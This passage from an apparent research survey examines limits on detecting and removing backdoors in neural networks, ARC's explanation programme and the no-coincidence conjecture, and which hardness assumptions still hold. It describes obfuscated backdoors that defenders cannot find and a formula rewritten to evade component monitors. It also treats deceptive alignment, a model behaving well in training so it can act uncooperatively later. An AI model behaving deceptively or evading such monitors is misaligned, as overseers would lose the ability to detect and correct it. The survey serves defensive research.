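If indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions exist, no efficient defence for polynomial-size Boolean circuits does more than negligibly better than guessing. The attacker starts with an obfuscated circuit for a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The attacker then replaces it with an obfuscated circuit that contains a "punctured" key, which can compute the function everywhere except at the trigger, and a flipped output for the trigger. Obfuscation hides the replacement, and the punctured key reveals nothing useful about the correct output at the trigger, so the defender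 can't tell that the stored output is wrong.

The two circuits differ on only one of 2ⁿ inputs. A defender with unlimited time would win easily, so the difficulty is entirely computational. ARC notes that Boolean circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks, so considering only neural networks in general doesn't avoid the problem. However, the attacker has to write the function directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if a backdoor enters only through the labels of poisoned training data, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can relearn it.

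### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They adapt a 1980s technique for getting correct answers from faulty programs.

*Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, 2026), a lecture by one of the paper's four authors, illustrates the technique with a faulty calculator. Suppose the calculator gets 15% of problems wrong, scattered at random, and a user needs 595 + 1431. If that sum is one of the faulty ones, repeating it won't help. The user instead picks a random number r and has the calculator work out 595 + r, then 1431 − r, then the sum of the two results. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, and a majority vote over 101 choices of r is right about 99% of the time, without the user ever finding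 out whether the calculator would have got 595 + 1431 wrong.

The method needs more care when applied to a model, because a malicious developer can choose which inputs the model gets wrong. Each query must look like an ordinary random input, because an accurate model answers almost all of those correctly.

Suppose the correct answers are a linear function of the inputs. The defender draws a random line through the input of interest and queries the model at two other points on it, each uniformly random on its own. If the model outputs 16 at a distance of 3 and 20 at a distance of 5, the function rises by 2 per unit, so its value at distance 0 is 10. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median. A backdoored model might output 50 on the input itself, but the defender never queries it there. For a polynomial of degree d, the same method uses d + 1 points on each line.

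An older defence, randomised smoothing, averages the model's outputs over small random changes to the input. It can work if the model is smooth, but an attacker who wants a wrong answer on one input can corrupt the whole neighbourhood around it without noticeably reducing overall accuracy. Evaluating the model at points spread across the whole input space avoids this problem.

The guarantee for linear and polynomial functions covers every input, including one the attacker picked. With overwhelming probability, the defender's answer is within a set tolerance of the answer from a clean reference function, which depends on the true data and not on the suspect model. The defender's answer is therefore nearly the same whether the model was clean or backdoored, so it doesn't reveal which it was.

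The guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with labelled samples. It also requires the true answers to be close to a function of the right kind, with inputs spread uniformly over a suitable region. The defender largely has to assume this second condition.

Removal is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model. For linear functions, the number of queries needed for removal doesn't grow with the number of input features, n, while learning from scratch requires samples at least in proportion to n. But extrapolating along a line magnifies small errors. To guarantee answers within 1 of the reference when n is 1,000, the basic method needs a model that is within 0.00005 of the truth on most inputs. If the noise in the true labels is harmless and the defender has some labelled samples, an improved method works with a much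 less accurate model.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also give a method that produces an entire clean model. It applies to Fourier-heavy functions, which include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. If each input is +1 or −1, any function can be written as a weighted sum of products of inputs. In a Fourier-heavy function, no nonzero weight is small. For example, the majority vote of three inputs is

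½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

The defender first queries the suspect model to find which products carry a large weight. An attacker can't change this list without making the model noticeably inaccurate. The defender then discards the model and estimates the weights from fresh labelled data, so nothing the attacker chose survives. This is easier than learning from scratch because querying the suspect model makes it easy to find the right products, which is otherwise the hard part. In the majority example, the guarantee holds only if the suspect model is wrong on at most about 0.17% of inputs.

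The two replies make nearly opposite assumptions about the attacker:

| | Catching the trigger | Removing the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the true function and the data distribution | the attacker | nature |
| Who chooses the trigger | chance | the attacker |
| Access to the suspect model | full description | queries only |
| What the defender must produce | a verdict on one input | an answer the attacker didn't influence |

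In the loan example from the work on undetectable backdoors, the detection game's guarantee doesn't cover the bank, because it holds only for random inputs and an applicant who buys a doctored application isn't submitting a random one. The removal guarantee does allow for a deliberately chosen trigger, but it would help the bank only if good lending decisions followed one of these simple functions.

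No removal method can work efficiently for all data. If the true function has no structure, querying a model on some inputs gives no information about the others, and removal is no more efficient than learning the function from scratch. In April 2026, Vafa listed the main open questions as what structure is necessary, how well removal works in practice, and whether natural language has anything like the structure that lets the calculator's user replace one sum with several random ones. Until someone answers the last question, there is no guarantee that removal works for language models.

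### Deceptive alignment

Part of the motivation for the detection game was deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. ARC treats this as a special kind of backdoor. A model that is cooperative on all inputs corresponds to the original function, the deceptive model to the backdoored one, and any input containing clues that training is over to the trigger. The training process corresponds to the attacker, since no person plants the backdoor.

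The statistical theorem looks encouraging at first. If developers increase training data roughly in proportion to model size, training would reveal and remove any difference between the deceptive and cooperative models that occurred often compared with 1/(VC dimension). The disagreement rate should therefore be small enough for retraining and voting to work.

ARC doubts that the defence would carry over to deceptive models. Retraining wins the game because random samples almost always miss a random trigger. A deceptive model's trigger isn't random, since it depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is still in training. Retraining from scratch could also produce another deceptive model, which would agree with the suspect model on the trigger, so the defender would accept it. ARC concludes that the method appears to exploit the flaw in the analogy.

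Other kinds of regularisation face a similar objection. They work if the backdoored function is stranger than the original. But one of the main worries about deceptive alignment is that many regularisers may favour it, for example because a general strategy of reasoning about consequences is simpler than a collection of specific habits. The nearby model that the regulariser favours could then be the deceptive one.

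Removing hidden behaviour without detecting it avoids the first objection, since the guarantee covers triggers of any kind. The second objection still applies in part. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues suggest that the clean reference could be whatever an honest training procedure would have produced, which is reasonable when the threat is a dishonest supplier. In deceptive alignment, honest training causes the fault, so matching its usual output offers no protection. The methods for linear and Fourier-heavy functions don't need this reference, because the structure of the true function determines the correct answer, but nobody has identified a comparable structure for cooperative behaviour.

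The result about circuits is less of an obstacle than it may seem. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as its cryptographic construction, though it finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense. In the construction, a defender with the attacker's original key could easily recognise the trigger. Developers can observe the whole training process, and records of it might help in a similar way.

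Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences. A deceptive model needs some mechanism to detect that it is no longer in training, and a defender might notice when this normally inactive mechanism becomes active. But they have few examples of such defences, and one obvious approach, watching each component for rare combinations of inputs, can fail.

Thomas Read found a counterexample among logic formulas. The original formula takes 30 inputs and outputs 1 when the last two are both 1. The backdoored version also outputs 1 when the first 29 are all 1, so the two differ on one input in about a billion. Written plainly, the backdoored formula has a part that checks those 29 inputs and almost never activates, which a monitor would notice. Read's equivalent version has no such part, and on random inputs each of its gates receives every possible combination of input values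 at least one time in eight. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might first rewrite the formula, but that would require working out what the formula does from how it is written, the task this reply was supposed to avoid.

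## The view that every learned behaviour has an explanation that can be found

Read's rewritten formula has no idle part for a monitor to watch, but anyone who saw Read rewrite it could explain why it behaves as it does. ARC, whose researchers devised the game of detecting a random trigger, believes that every behaviour a network learns, however surprising, also has an explanation. On this view, an algorithm might be able to build that explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. This is the most direct theoretical answer to the hardness results. Reading finished weights can be infeasible, so the proposed algorithm would not start from them.

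### Coincidences and reasons

The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians are often confident of statements that nobody has proved. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) recounts his proposal that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that all ten digits are equally common in π, but there is no sign of a reason for any digit to be more common than the others. If 3 made up 11% of the digits, mathematicians would expect someone to find out why, even if nobody could prove it.

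Prime numbers provide a real example of a pattern that looks like a coincidence but for which mathematicians have an informal explanation. Up to a given limit, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 tend to slightly outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1. Below 100, there are 13 primes of the first kind and 11 of the second.

ARC considers a trained network another such case, because it predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights would. If Gowers is right, something about the network's structure must explain this.

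### A conjecture about circuits

Gowers's principle is too informal to prove or refute, so ARC proposed a precise version for reversible circuits. These are Boolean circuits in which every gate can run backwards, so the output always determines the input. The circuit C maps 3n bits to 3n bits. The surprising property, P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

With n = 5, the circuit has 15 bits, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs end in five zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 32 chance of giving an output that also ends in five zeros, so about 32 of them should do so. The chance that none does is

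(1 − 1/32)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ e⁻³²

which is roughly one in 100 trillion. In general the chance is about e to the power −2ⁿ, so for n = 10 it is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵.

Circuits with the property do exist. One example applies NOT to every bit, which turns the final zeros into ones. It has the property because of its structure, and ARC conjectures that there is always some such structure to point to. More exactly, it conjectures that there is an efficient algorithm V, the verifier, which reads a circuit together with a string of advice and then accepts or rejects, such that:

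- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

ARC chose this odd property after simpler ones failed. Its first attempt used circuits that output 1 on every input. Many natural ways of generating ordinary circuits at random mostly produce circuits with a constant output, so a constant output isn't surprising. A verifier could also do well without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Such testing doesn't work for property P when n is large, because with n = 100, a random circuit breaks the property on only about one in 10³⁰ of the inputs that end in zeros.

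The advice doesn't have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit with n = 5 leaves its first five bits unchanged and scrambles the other ten. The end of the output then depends only on the middle five input bits, so there are 32 cases to consider instead of 1,024, and the chance that none of them breaks the property is about 36%. V has to accept every circuit of this kind that has the property. Advice that points out the unchanged bits should be enough to make V accept, so V will also accept many similar circuits that lack the property.

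### Why 99% and not 100%

If V never accepted a circuit without the property, the advice would be a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt.

Any logic formula with n variables can be turned into a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits. If the first block satisfies the formula, the circuit leaves its input unchanged. Otherwise it flips every bit of the third block. An input ending in n zeros therefore gives an output ending in n zeros exactly when its first block satisfies the formula, so the circuit has property P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Infallible advice for these circuits would then be a short proof of unsatisfiability, so every problem in coNP would also be in NP.

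The conjecture avoids this consequence by letting V make mistakes on 1% of random circuits. The circuits built from formulas are far from random, so V could be wrong about all the satisfiable ones.

The exact 99% figure may not matter much. Under an extra assumption about how reductions treat the circuits on which V errs, the conjecture implies a stronger version in which, for any ε above zero, V wrongly accepts at most a fraction ε of the circuits without the property. But the advice and V's running time may grow exponentially in 1/ε, so this amplification never reaches 100%.

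The conjecture will be hard to prove or disprove. It would be true if NP and coNP were equal, so a disproof would also prove that P ≠ NP. ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove the conjecture even if it is true, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property purely by chance. ARC still thinks someone could find a verifier that seems to work. If the conjecture were false, ARC might lose confidence that networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

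### Random networks as a test case

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for networks to replace them. The estimate of e⁻³² relied on a random circuit's outputs being almost independent, but the outputs of a random network are often dependent on one another.

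Dunbar and Aaronson studied very wide networks with random weights, using an approximation that ignores small effects of finite width. They found that outputs for different inputs become nearly independent in deep networks only if the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed values. ReLU doesn't meet this condition because its average is about 0.4. If two inputs start out uncorrelated, the correlation between their values is 0.32 after one layer of ReLUs, 0.49 after two and eventually close to 1, so the network hardly distinguishes between them. Subtracting the average from the ReLU makes it meet the condition.

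For networks that pass the test, Dunbar and Aaronson suggest a new rare property, that no input in a given set makes every output negative. They don't settle whether the conjecture holds for these networks. They would take its truth as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, but if it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and they would expect some inside AI models.

A proof of the conjecture would be of limited use to an auditor, because it would show that good advice exists for every circuit with the property, including obfuscated ones, but not that anyone can find it.

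### Matching random sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more practical goal, to predict a network's average output at least as well as random sampling can. *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why this might help with rare disasters. Suppose a model's output is catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸, and sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate it. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate the probability of each from about a million runs and multiply the results.

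ARC wants such estimates to be mechanistic, meaning that they follow from the network's structure instead of generalising from sample runs. ARC has no formal definition of the term but gives an example in which the available explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs to the rest. Unlike the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, a mechanistic estimate doesn't have to bound every possible error.

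ARC's matching sampling principle is that for every network architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the weights there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε > 0:

- G takes at most a constant factor longer than running the network 1/ε² times;
- G's average squared error is no larger than that of sampling with 1/ε² runs;
- G is mechanistic.

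The second condition is

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

Here the network's input has two parts, c and x, and G has to estimate the average output over all x for a randomly chosen c. If G had to estimate only one average, the explanation could simply state it.

ARC illustrates the principle with a circuit that reads 100 bits. A rough analysis suggests an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling would take about 10,000 runs. The difference may arise because different gates reuse the same inputs, which can be included in the explanation. It may also arise because only the first 10 bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The 49% has no deeper reason, so the explanation only has to identify the 10 bits, and G can check the combinations itself.

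If G has time to check only half of the 1,024 combinations, it does only slightly better than sampling. This is why ARC aims to match sampling in general, not beat it. But matching sampling isn't enough to find a backdoor with a single trigger, since sampling would almost certainly miss it too. ARC hopes that a mechanistic method that matches sampling on every network would do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

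### Building the explanation during training

The matching sampling principle is about whether an explanation exists, and ARC's "train and explain" version also covers finding one. For every training algorithm T, which turns a random seed s into weights T(s), there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation E(s) and takes at most a constant factor longer than T. The estimates have to match sampling on average over both seeds and c.

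The seed contains every random choice made in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. E can therefore follow training step by step and add to the explanation as the network acquires structure. If this took as much computation as training, it would double the total, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

This avoids the problem in the hardness results, where someone receives finished weights and has to work backwards. For example, E would have the random numbers that the dishonest trainer tampers with in Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, and every step that used them.

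The approach suits developers better than outside auditors, because G doesn't check whether the explanation is true. ARC gives the example of a training algorithm that tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. E can detect this selection but can't prove it concisely, so G has to use the explanation unverified. A version of G that checked the explanation might take |θ| times as long, where |θ| is the size of the weights, and ARC doesn't expect that to be feasible. An auditor would therefore have to obtain a trustworthy record of the training run or rely on an explanation from the company being audited.

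Cryptography also complicates ARC's idea that an explanation could describe a structured probability distribution from which the weights could plausibly be a random draw, which amounts to compressing them. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), this doesn't quite work as stated. If a model starts by computing a one-way function of its own weights, the explanation may need to compress the function's output instead, because the weights could look random even though the output is highly structured. This problem with the compression idea doesn't refute the principle.

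### Estimates for random networks

ARC's strongest result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate a randomly weighted network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network.

The average output of a single neuron is simple to calculate. Suppose the neuron has weights 0.6 and 0.8 on two independent inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The weighted sum is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the average after the ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The ReLU outputs are not normal, but in a wide network each neuron in the next layer adds up hundreds of them, and the total is close to normal again.

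Wu and colleagues track the remaining difference using cumulants, statistics that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs, calculates how each layer changes them, up to some maximum order K, and then reads off the mean of the output. The calculation is approximate at each activation function, because the algorithm replaces the function with a series of polynomials and drops the later terms. Cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once need more exact treatment, since otherwise the error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider.

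For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an average squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their fastest algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and applies when ε² is at most about 1/n².

The algorithm was tested on ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion sample runs to establish the right answers. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 on networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. The best versions also often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had seriously optimised the code for the hardware.

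The method did particularly well on rare events. Wu and colleagues tested this by estimating the probability that a value in the last layer exceeded 3. With 5,695 runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. With a similar amount of computation, the new method had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that threshold. It still beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than the threshold, or about 1 in 57 million.

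A developer could also train a network to reduce such an estimate directly, which might teach it to avoid a dangerous event that never occurs in the training samples. As a first demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 in this way to imitate a random network of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates are reliable only for random networks.

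The main gap in the result is that it covers only random networks, which nobody needs to audit. In a trained network, particular higher-order cumulants can become important, and there are too many to track. At width 256, for example, there are over four billion combinations of four neurons, counting repeats and different orderings. ARC hopes that advice updated at every training step could identify the cumulants that matter. It compares the project to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and updating the advice is the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder. Even for random networks, matching sampling is an open problem when the networks are very deep or narrow.

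### Facts with no reason inside the network

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left after becoming very sceptical of its plan. Matolcsi's main concern was that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data, and they did so because of American history. An explanation of the model has to include the pairing as a brute fact. But if it can include brute facts, it might also include as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, which could be equally true of a deceptive model during testing.

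Matolcsi also doubted that an algorithm for finding explanations would use its compute on the right ones. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. An algorithm that looked for such connections could use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything relevant to deception. The model's success may also depend on tools, websites and people, and its weights don't explain why those behave as they do.

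Matolcsi doubted Gowers's principle itself. One possible counterexample was the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids of 1s and −1s. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but nobody at ARC could find a simple argument for it. Matolcsi put the chance that ARC's full plan would work at about 0%.

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, replied that the plan had become clearer and bolder. ARC now expects to explain everything about a purely computational system. For example, it no longer treats the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact, because how much a program's chances fall when it loses its queen depends only on the rules and the two programs. Brute facts are needed only when the inputs come from an unknown source, such as text from the internet. ARC would then look for the simplest facts that account for the model's performance,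 such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". It would not expect these to include the fact that a particular model always behaves well, which is about as complicated as the model itself.

ARC has also dropped the idea of finding a separate explanation for each behaviour. It now wants a single explanation, about as long as the weights, that helps answer typical questions about the model. The estimator would compute details without structure as needed. ARC would learn facts about tools and other parts of the environment from data, as the model does, but would still have to decide which facts to learn.

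These replies make the plan easier to test, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure on a purely computational task by calling the behaviour a brute fact. But they don't yet answer Matolcsi's main concern, since ARC has not tried to separate facts about the world from the workings of a real model. Christiano doesn't expect to test this until ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings.

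### The odds

*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes ARC's plan as two bets. One is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which Christiano considers very likely. The other is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, and Christiano puts the odds of this at less than 50-50. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

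The argument for the second bet is that mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent finds much more complex behaviours, so perhaps it can find their explanations too. This is fairly weak evidence, because phenomena that people can discover without a computer may be unusually easy to explain. Christiano also acknowledges that ARC can't yet fully explain even the models in AlgZoo, its collection of small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks.

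One reader objected that the plan sounded like a bet on P = NP, and Christiano denied that the two were related. This seems right for the matching sampling principle, which requires only the accuracy that sampling provides. If one choice of values in 2¹⁰⁰ satisfies a formula, an estimator can put the proportion of satisfying choices at roughly zero without finding that one or determining whether it exists.

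### Whether people could understand the explanations

ARC doesn't expect people to understand its explanations, which might be as large and incomprehensible as the networks. An algorithm would use them to answer questions. For example, Christiano says that if someone asked how likely a chess program was to win, ARC's methods would give a lower estimate in games where the program wasn't trying to win, but they would never report that it wasn't trying.

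Most interpretability researchers want explanations that people can understand, which requires a further assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The strong form is that people could understand everything important about how an AI system behaves, given enough time, good explanations and suitable tools, and the weak form is that they could understand most of it. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which nobody can translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability research can't succeed in explaining networks to people unless at least the weak form holds, but they offer no arguments that either form is true. They also leave it to future work to define which kinds of intelligence the principle covers.

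*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) argues that if a model performs well on a complex task, no explanation of it can be both completely faithful and short enough for a person to read.

These positions make different claims about existence, finding and human understanding:

| Position | Does an explanation exist? | Can anyone find it? | Could people understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
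| No-coincidence conjecture (ARC) | Yes, for circuits with property P | No claim | No claim |
| Matching sampling principle (ARC) | Yes, for all weights | No claim | Not in general |
| "Train and explain" (ARC) | Yes | Yes, at a cost similar to training | Not in general |
| Christiano's own estimate | Very likely | Less than 50-50 | Not expected |
| Explanatory optimism (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) | Yes | Possibly with difficulty | Yes, all or most of what matters |
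| Suzuki and Wang | Yes, since the model's own code is one | No claim | Not if it must be completely faithful |

Of the answers in the last column, only Suzuki and Wang's rests on a proof. They consider an explanation e from which a fixed program can calculate Q(y | x), the probability that the model gives the answer y to the question x. Apart from a logarithmic term and a constant, they prove that

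(length of e in bits) + log₂(1/Q(y | x)) ≥ C(y | x)

where C(y | x), the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. The explanation supplies the model's probabilities, and with an efficient code based on them, it takes about log₂(1/Q(y | x)) further bits to pick out y. The explanation and those bits together amount to a program for y, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest one. If the model is good, it gives correct answers a high probability and the second term is small. When the correct answers are complex, the explanation therefore has to be long.

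This limit is weak when the output is short, because the shortest program for y is never much longer than y itself. A program can always contain y and print it. A reply of 3,000 plain-text characters takes up about 21,000 bits, so the inequality can't require an explanation of that reply to be much longer than that. The limit could require longer explanations for larger outputs, such as images. It also applies only to completely faithful explanations. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining just the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, which is compatible with the weak form of explanatory optimism. The result is also compatible with ARC's plan, in which the explanation can be as long as the weights and only an algorithm has to read it.

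## Which hardness assumptions the limits rest on and which still stand

Suzuki and Wang's inequality holds without any unproven assumption, but most of the limits on auditors depend on one. These results show that a task is infeasible if some other problem is hard, which nobody has proved. If someone finds a fast algorithm for that other problem, the theorem remains true but no longer limits auditors. This risk became more concrete in late 2026, when AI systems refuted a famous hardness assumption and two AI companies announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

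In the table, FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems. NP and Σ₂ᵖ are the first two levels of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that "collapses" if two neighbouring levels are equal.

| Result | Assumption | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No efficient method finds the smallest change or smallest circuit in every network (Barceló and colleagues, Adolfi and colleagues) | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
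| Finding the smallest global circuit does not reduce to one satisfiability problem (Adolfi and colleagues) | NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ | Unaffected |
| Finding a sufficient circuit stays hard even if the circuit is small (Adolfi and colleagues) | FPT ≠ W[1] | Open, with less support than before |
| Queries cannot reveal a backdoor (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One-way functions exist | Unaffected |
| Weights cannot reveal a backdoor in cosine networks (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Lattice problems are hard | Slightly faster attacks, none efficient |
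| Weights cannot reveal a backdoor in ReLU networks with a random hidden layer (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Sparse PCA is hard on average | Outside the scope of the new attacks |
| Weights cannot reveal a backdoor in obfuscated networks (Kalavasis and colleagues), and no efficient defender recognises triggers in general circuits (Christiano and colleagues) | iO and one-way functions | Not refuted, but iO needs several assumptions |
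| Reading a model cannot show whether it has learned anything (Moitra and colleagues) | iO and unique signatures | As above |
| Some shallow threshold networks always reveal more than their behaviour (Barak and colleagues) | Factoring is hard | Unclear |
| No test reliably detects tampering with a compressing random first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues), and a developer can outlast an auditor with a fixed time limit (Moitra and colleagues) | Nothing | Proved |

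P ≠ NP is the weakest assumption here, since each of the others implies it. The basic theorems about explanation queries need only P ≠ NP, so they would still apply if the cryptographic assumptions in the table all failed, provided P ≠ NP held. If P = NP, none of the conditional results apply.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

None of the results in the table assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which was refuted in October. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced ETH in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas with three variables in each clause. Trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. ETH was the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. This is a much stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which would be true even if 3-SAT took only n^(log n) steps.

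OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its algorithm handles formulas with n variables, m clauses and any fixed clause length in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

Anthropic then published its own algorithm, which an internal Claude model had discovered, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, and both companies produced proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. By late November there was a simpler refutation, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

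The exponent in OpenAI's bound grows only slightly more slowly than n. With base-2 logarithms and no constant factor, it is still about 0.97n for a formula with a million variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it performs an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm doesn't help anyone audit a network.

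It doesn't weaken the NP-hardness results either, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still far slower than polynomial. Fortnow adds that the result gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The same applies to an explanation query unless its translation into 3-SAT is unusually compact.

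### What the W[1]-hardness results lose

The refutation does matter for the claim that small circuits are hard to find. Adolfi and colleagues proved that claim by a reduction from the clique problem, and ETH would have implied that clique is not fixed-parameter tractable, according to the encyclopedia article *Exponential time hypothesis*.

To see why, take a 3-SAT formula with m clauses and divide the clauses into k groups. For each group, draw one point for each assignment to its variables that satisfies all its clauses. Join two points from different groups if they give the same values to any variables they share. A clique of k points then contains one point from each group, and these points agree on all shared variables, so together they give an assignment that satisfies the whole formula.

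Each clause has seven satisfying combinations, so a group of m/k clauses contributes at most 7^(m/k) points. If clique were fixed-parameter tractable, an algorithm could find the clique in time f(k) · (k · 7^(m/k))^c, where c is a constant. If k grew slowly enough with m, this would be smaller than 2^(εm) for any ε > 0. ETH rules out such a running time, since a standard lemma shows that the assumption is the same whether stated in terms of variables or clauses. ETH therefore also rules out a fixed-parameter algorithm for clique.

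Such algorithms for 3-SAT now exist, so this argument no longer shows that clique is hard. But they don't show that clique is easy either. Translating clique directly into a formula, with binary numbers to name the chosen points, produces clauses that get longer as the graph grows, and the new algorithm only covers clauses of a fixed length.

Parameterized complexity has a class, M[1], that separates the two questions. Its typical problem is to decide whether a 3-SAT formula of size k log N is satisfiable, where N is the official input length and k is the parameter. Trying every assignment takes about Nᵏ steps. The classes are nested:

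FPT ⊆ M[1] ⊆ W[1]

ETH is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1], so the refutation shows that FPT = M[1]. If the new algorithm divides the exponent k log N by a slowly growing factor, the running time is only about N once that factor reaches k. Before then, k log N is bounded by a function of k alone, and so is the running time. Whether W[1] is larger than FPT remains open.

The W[1]-hardness theorem still holds. A fixed-parameter algorithm for finding small sufficient circuits would give one for clique and for every other problem in W[1]. But the theorem has lost one of the main reasons for believing that no such algorithm exists, along with a more precise bound. As Fortnow notes, ETH implied that no algorithm finds a clique of size k in time f(k) · n^o(k), so trying all combinations was essentially the best possible method. FPT ≠ W[1] excludes only algorithms whose exponent of n does not grow with k.

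For a clique of 50 points among 1,000, nᵏ is 10¹⁵⁰, while an algorithm with exponent √k would need about 10²¹ steps, ignoring f(k). ETH ruled out the second algorithm, but FPT ≠ W[1] doesn't. The lost bound for circuits was already weaker, because the reduction turns a clique of k points into a circuit of k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 neurons. For a circuit of s neurons, the bound therefore ruled out only exponents that grow more slowly than √s.

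Restricting a network's depth is no more promising than before, because the hardness result for four-layer networks assumes only P ≠ NP. Fortnow points out that the failure of ETH doesn't make its consequences false. Small circuits may be just as hard to find as researchers thought, but the argument for this is now weaker.

### Lattice problems and sparse PCA

The backdoor in cosine networks depends on the hardness of lattice problems, which also came under attack in 2026. In November, Anthropic shared results about these problems with cryptographers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the most prominent result as a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time (n^O(log n) when one other quantity is fixed).

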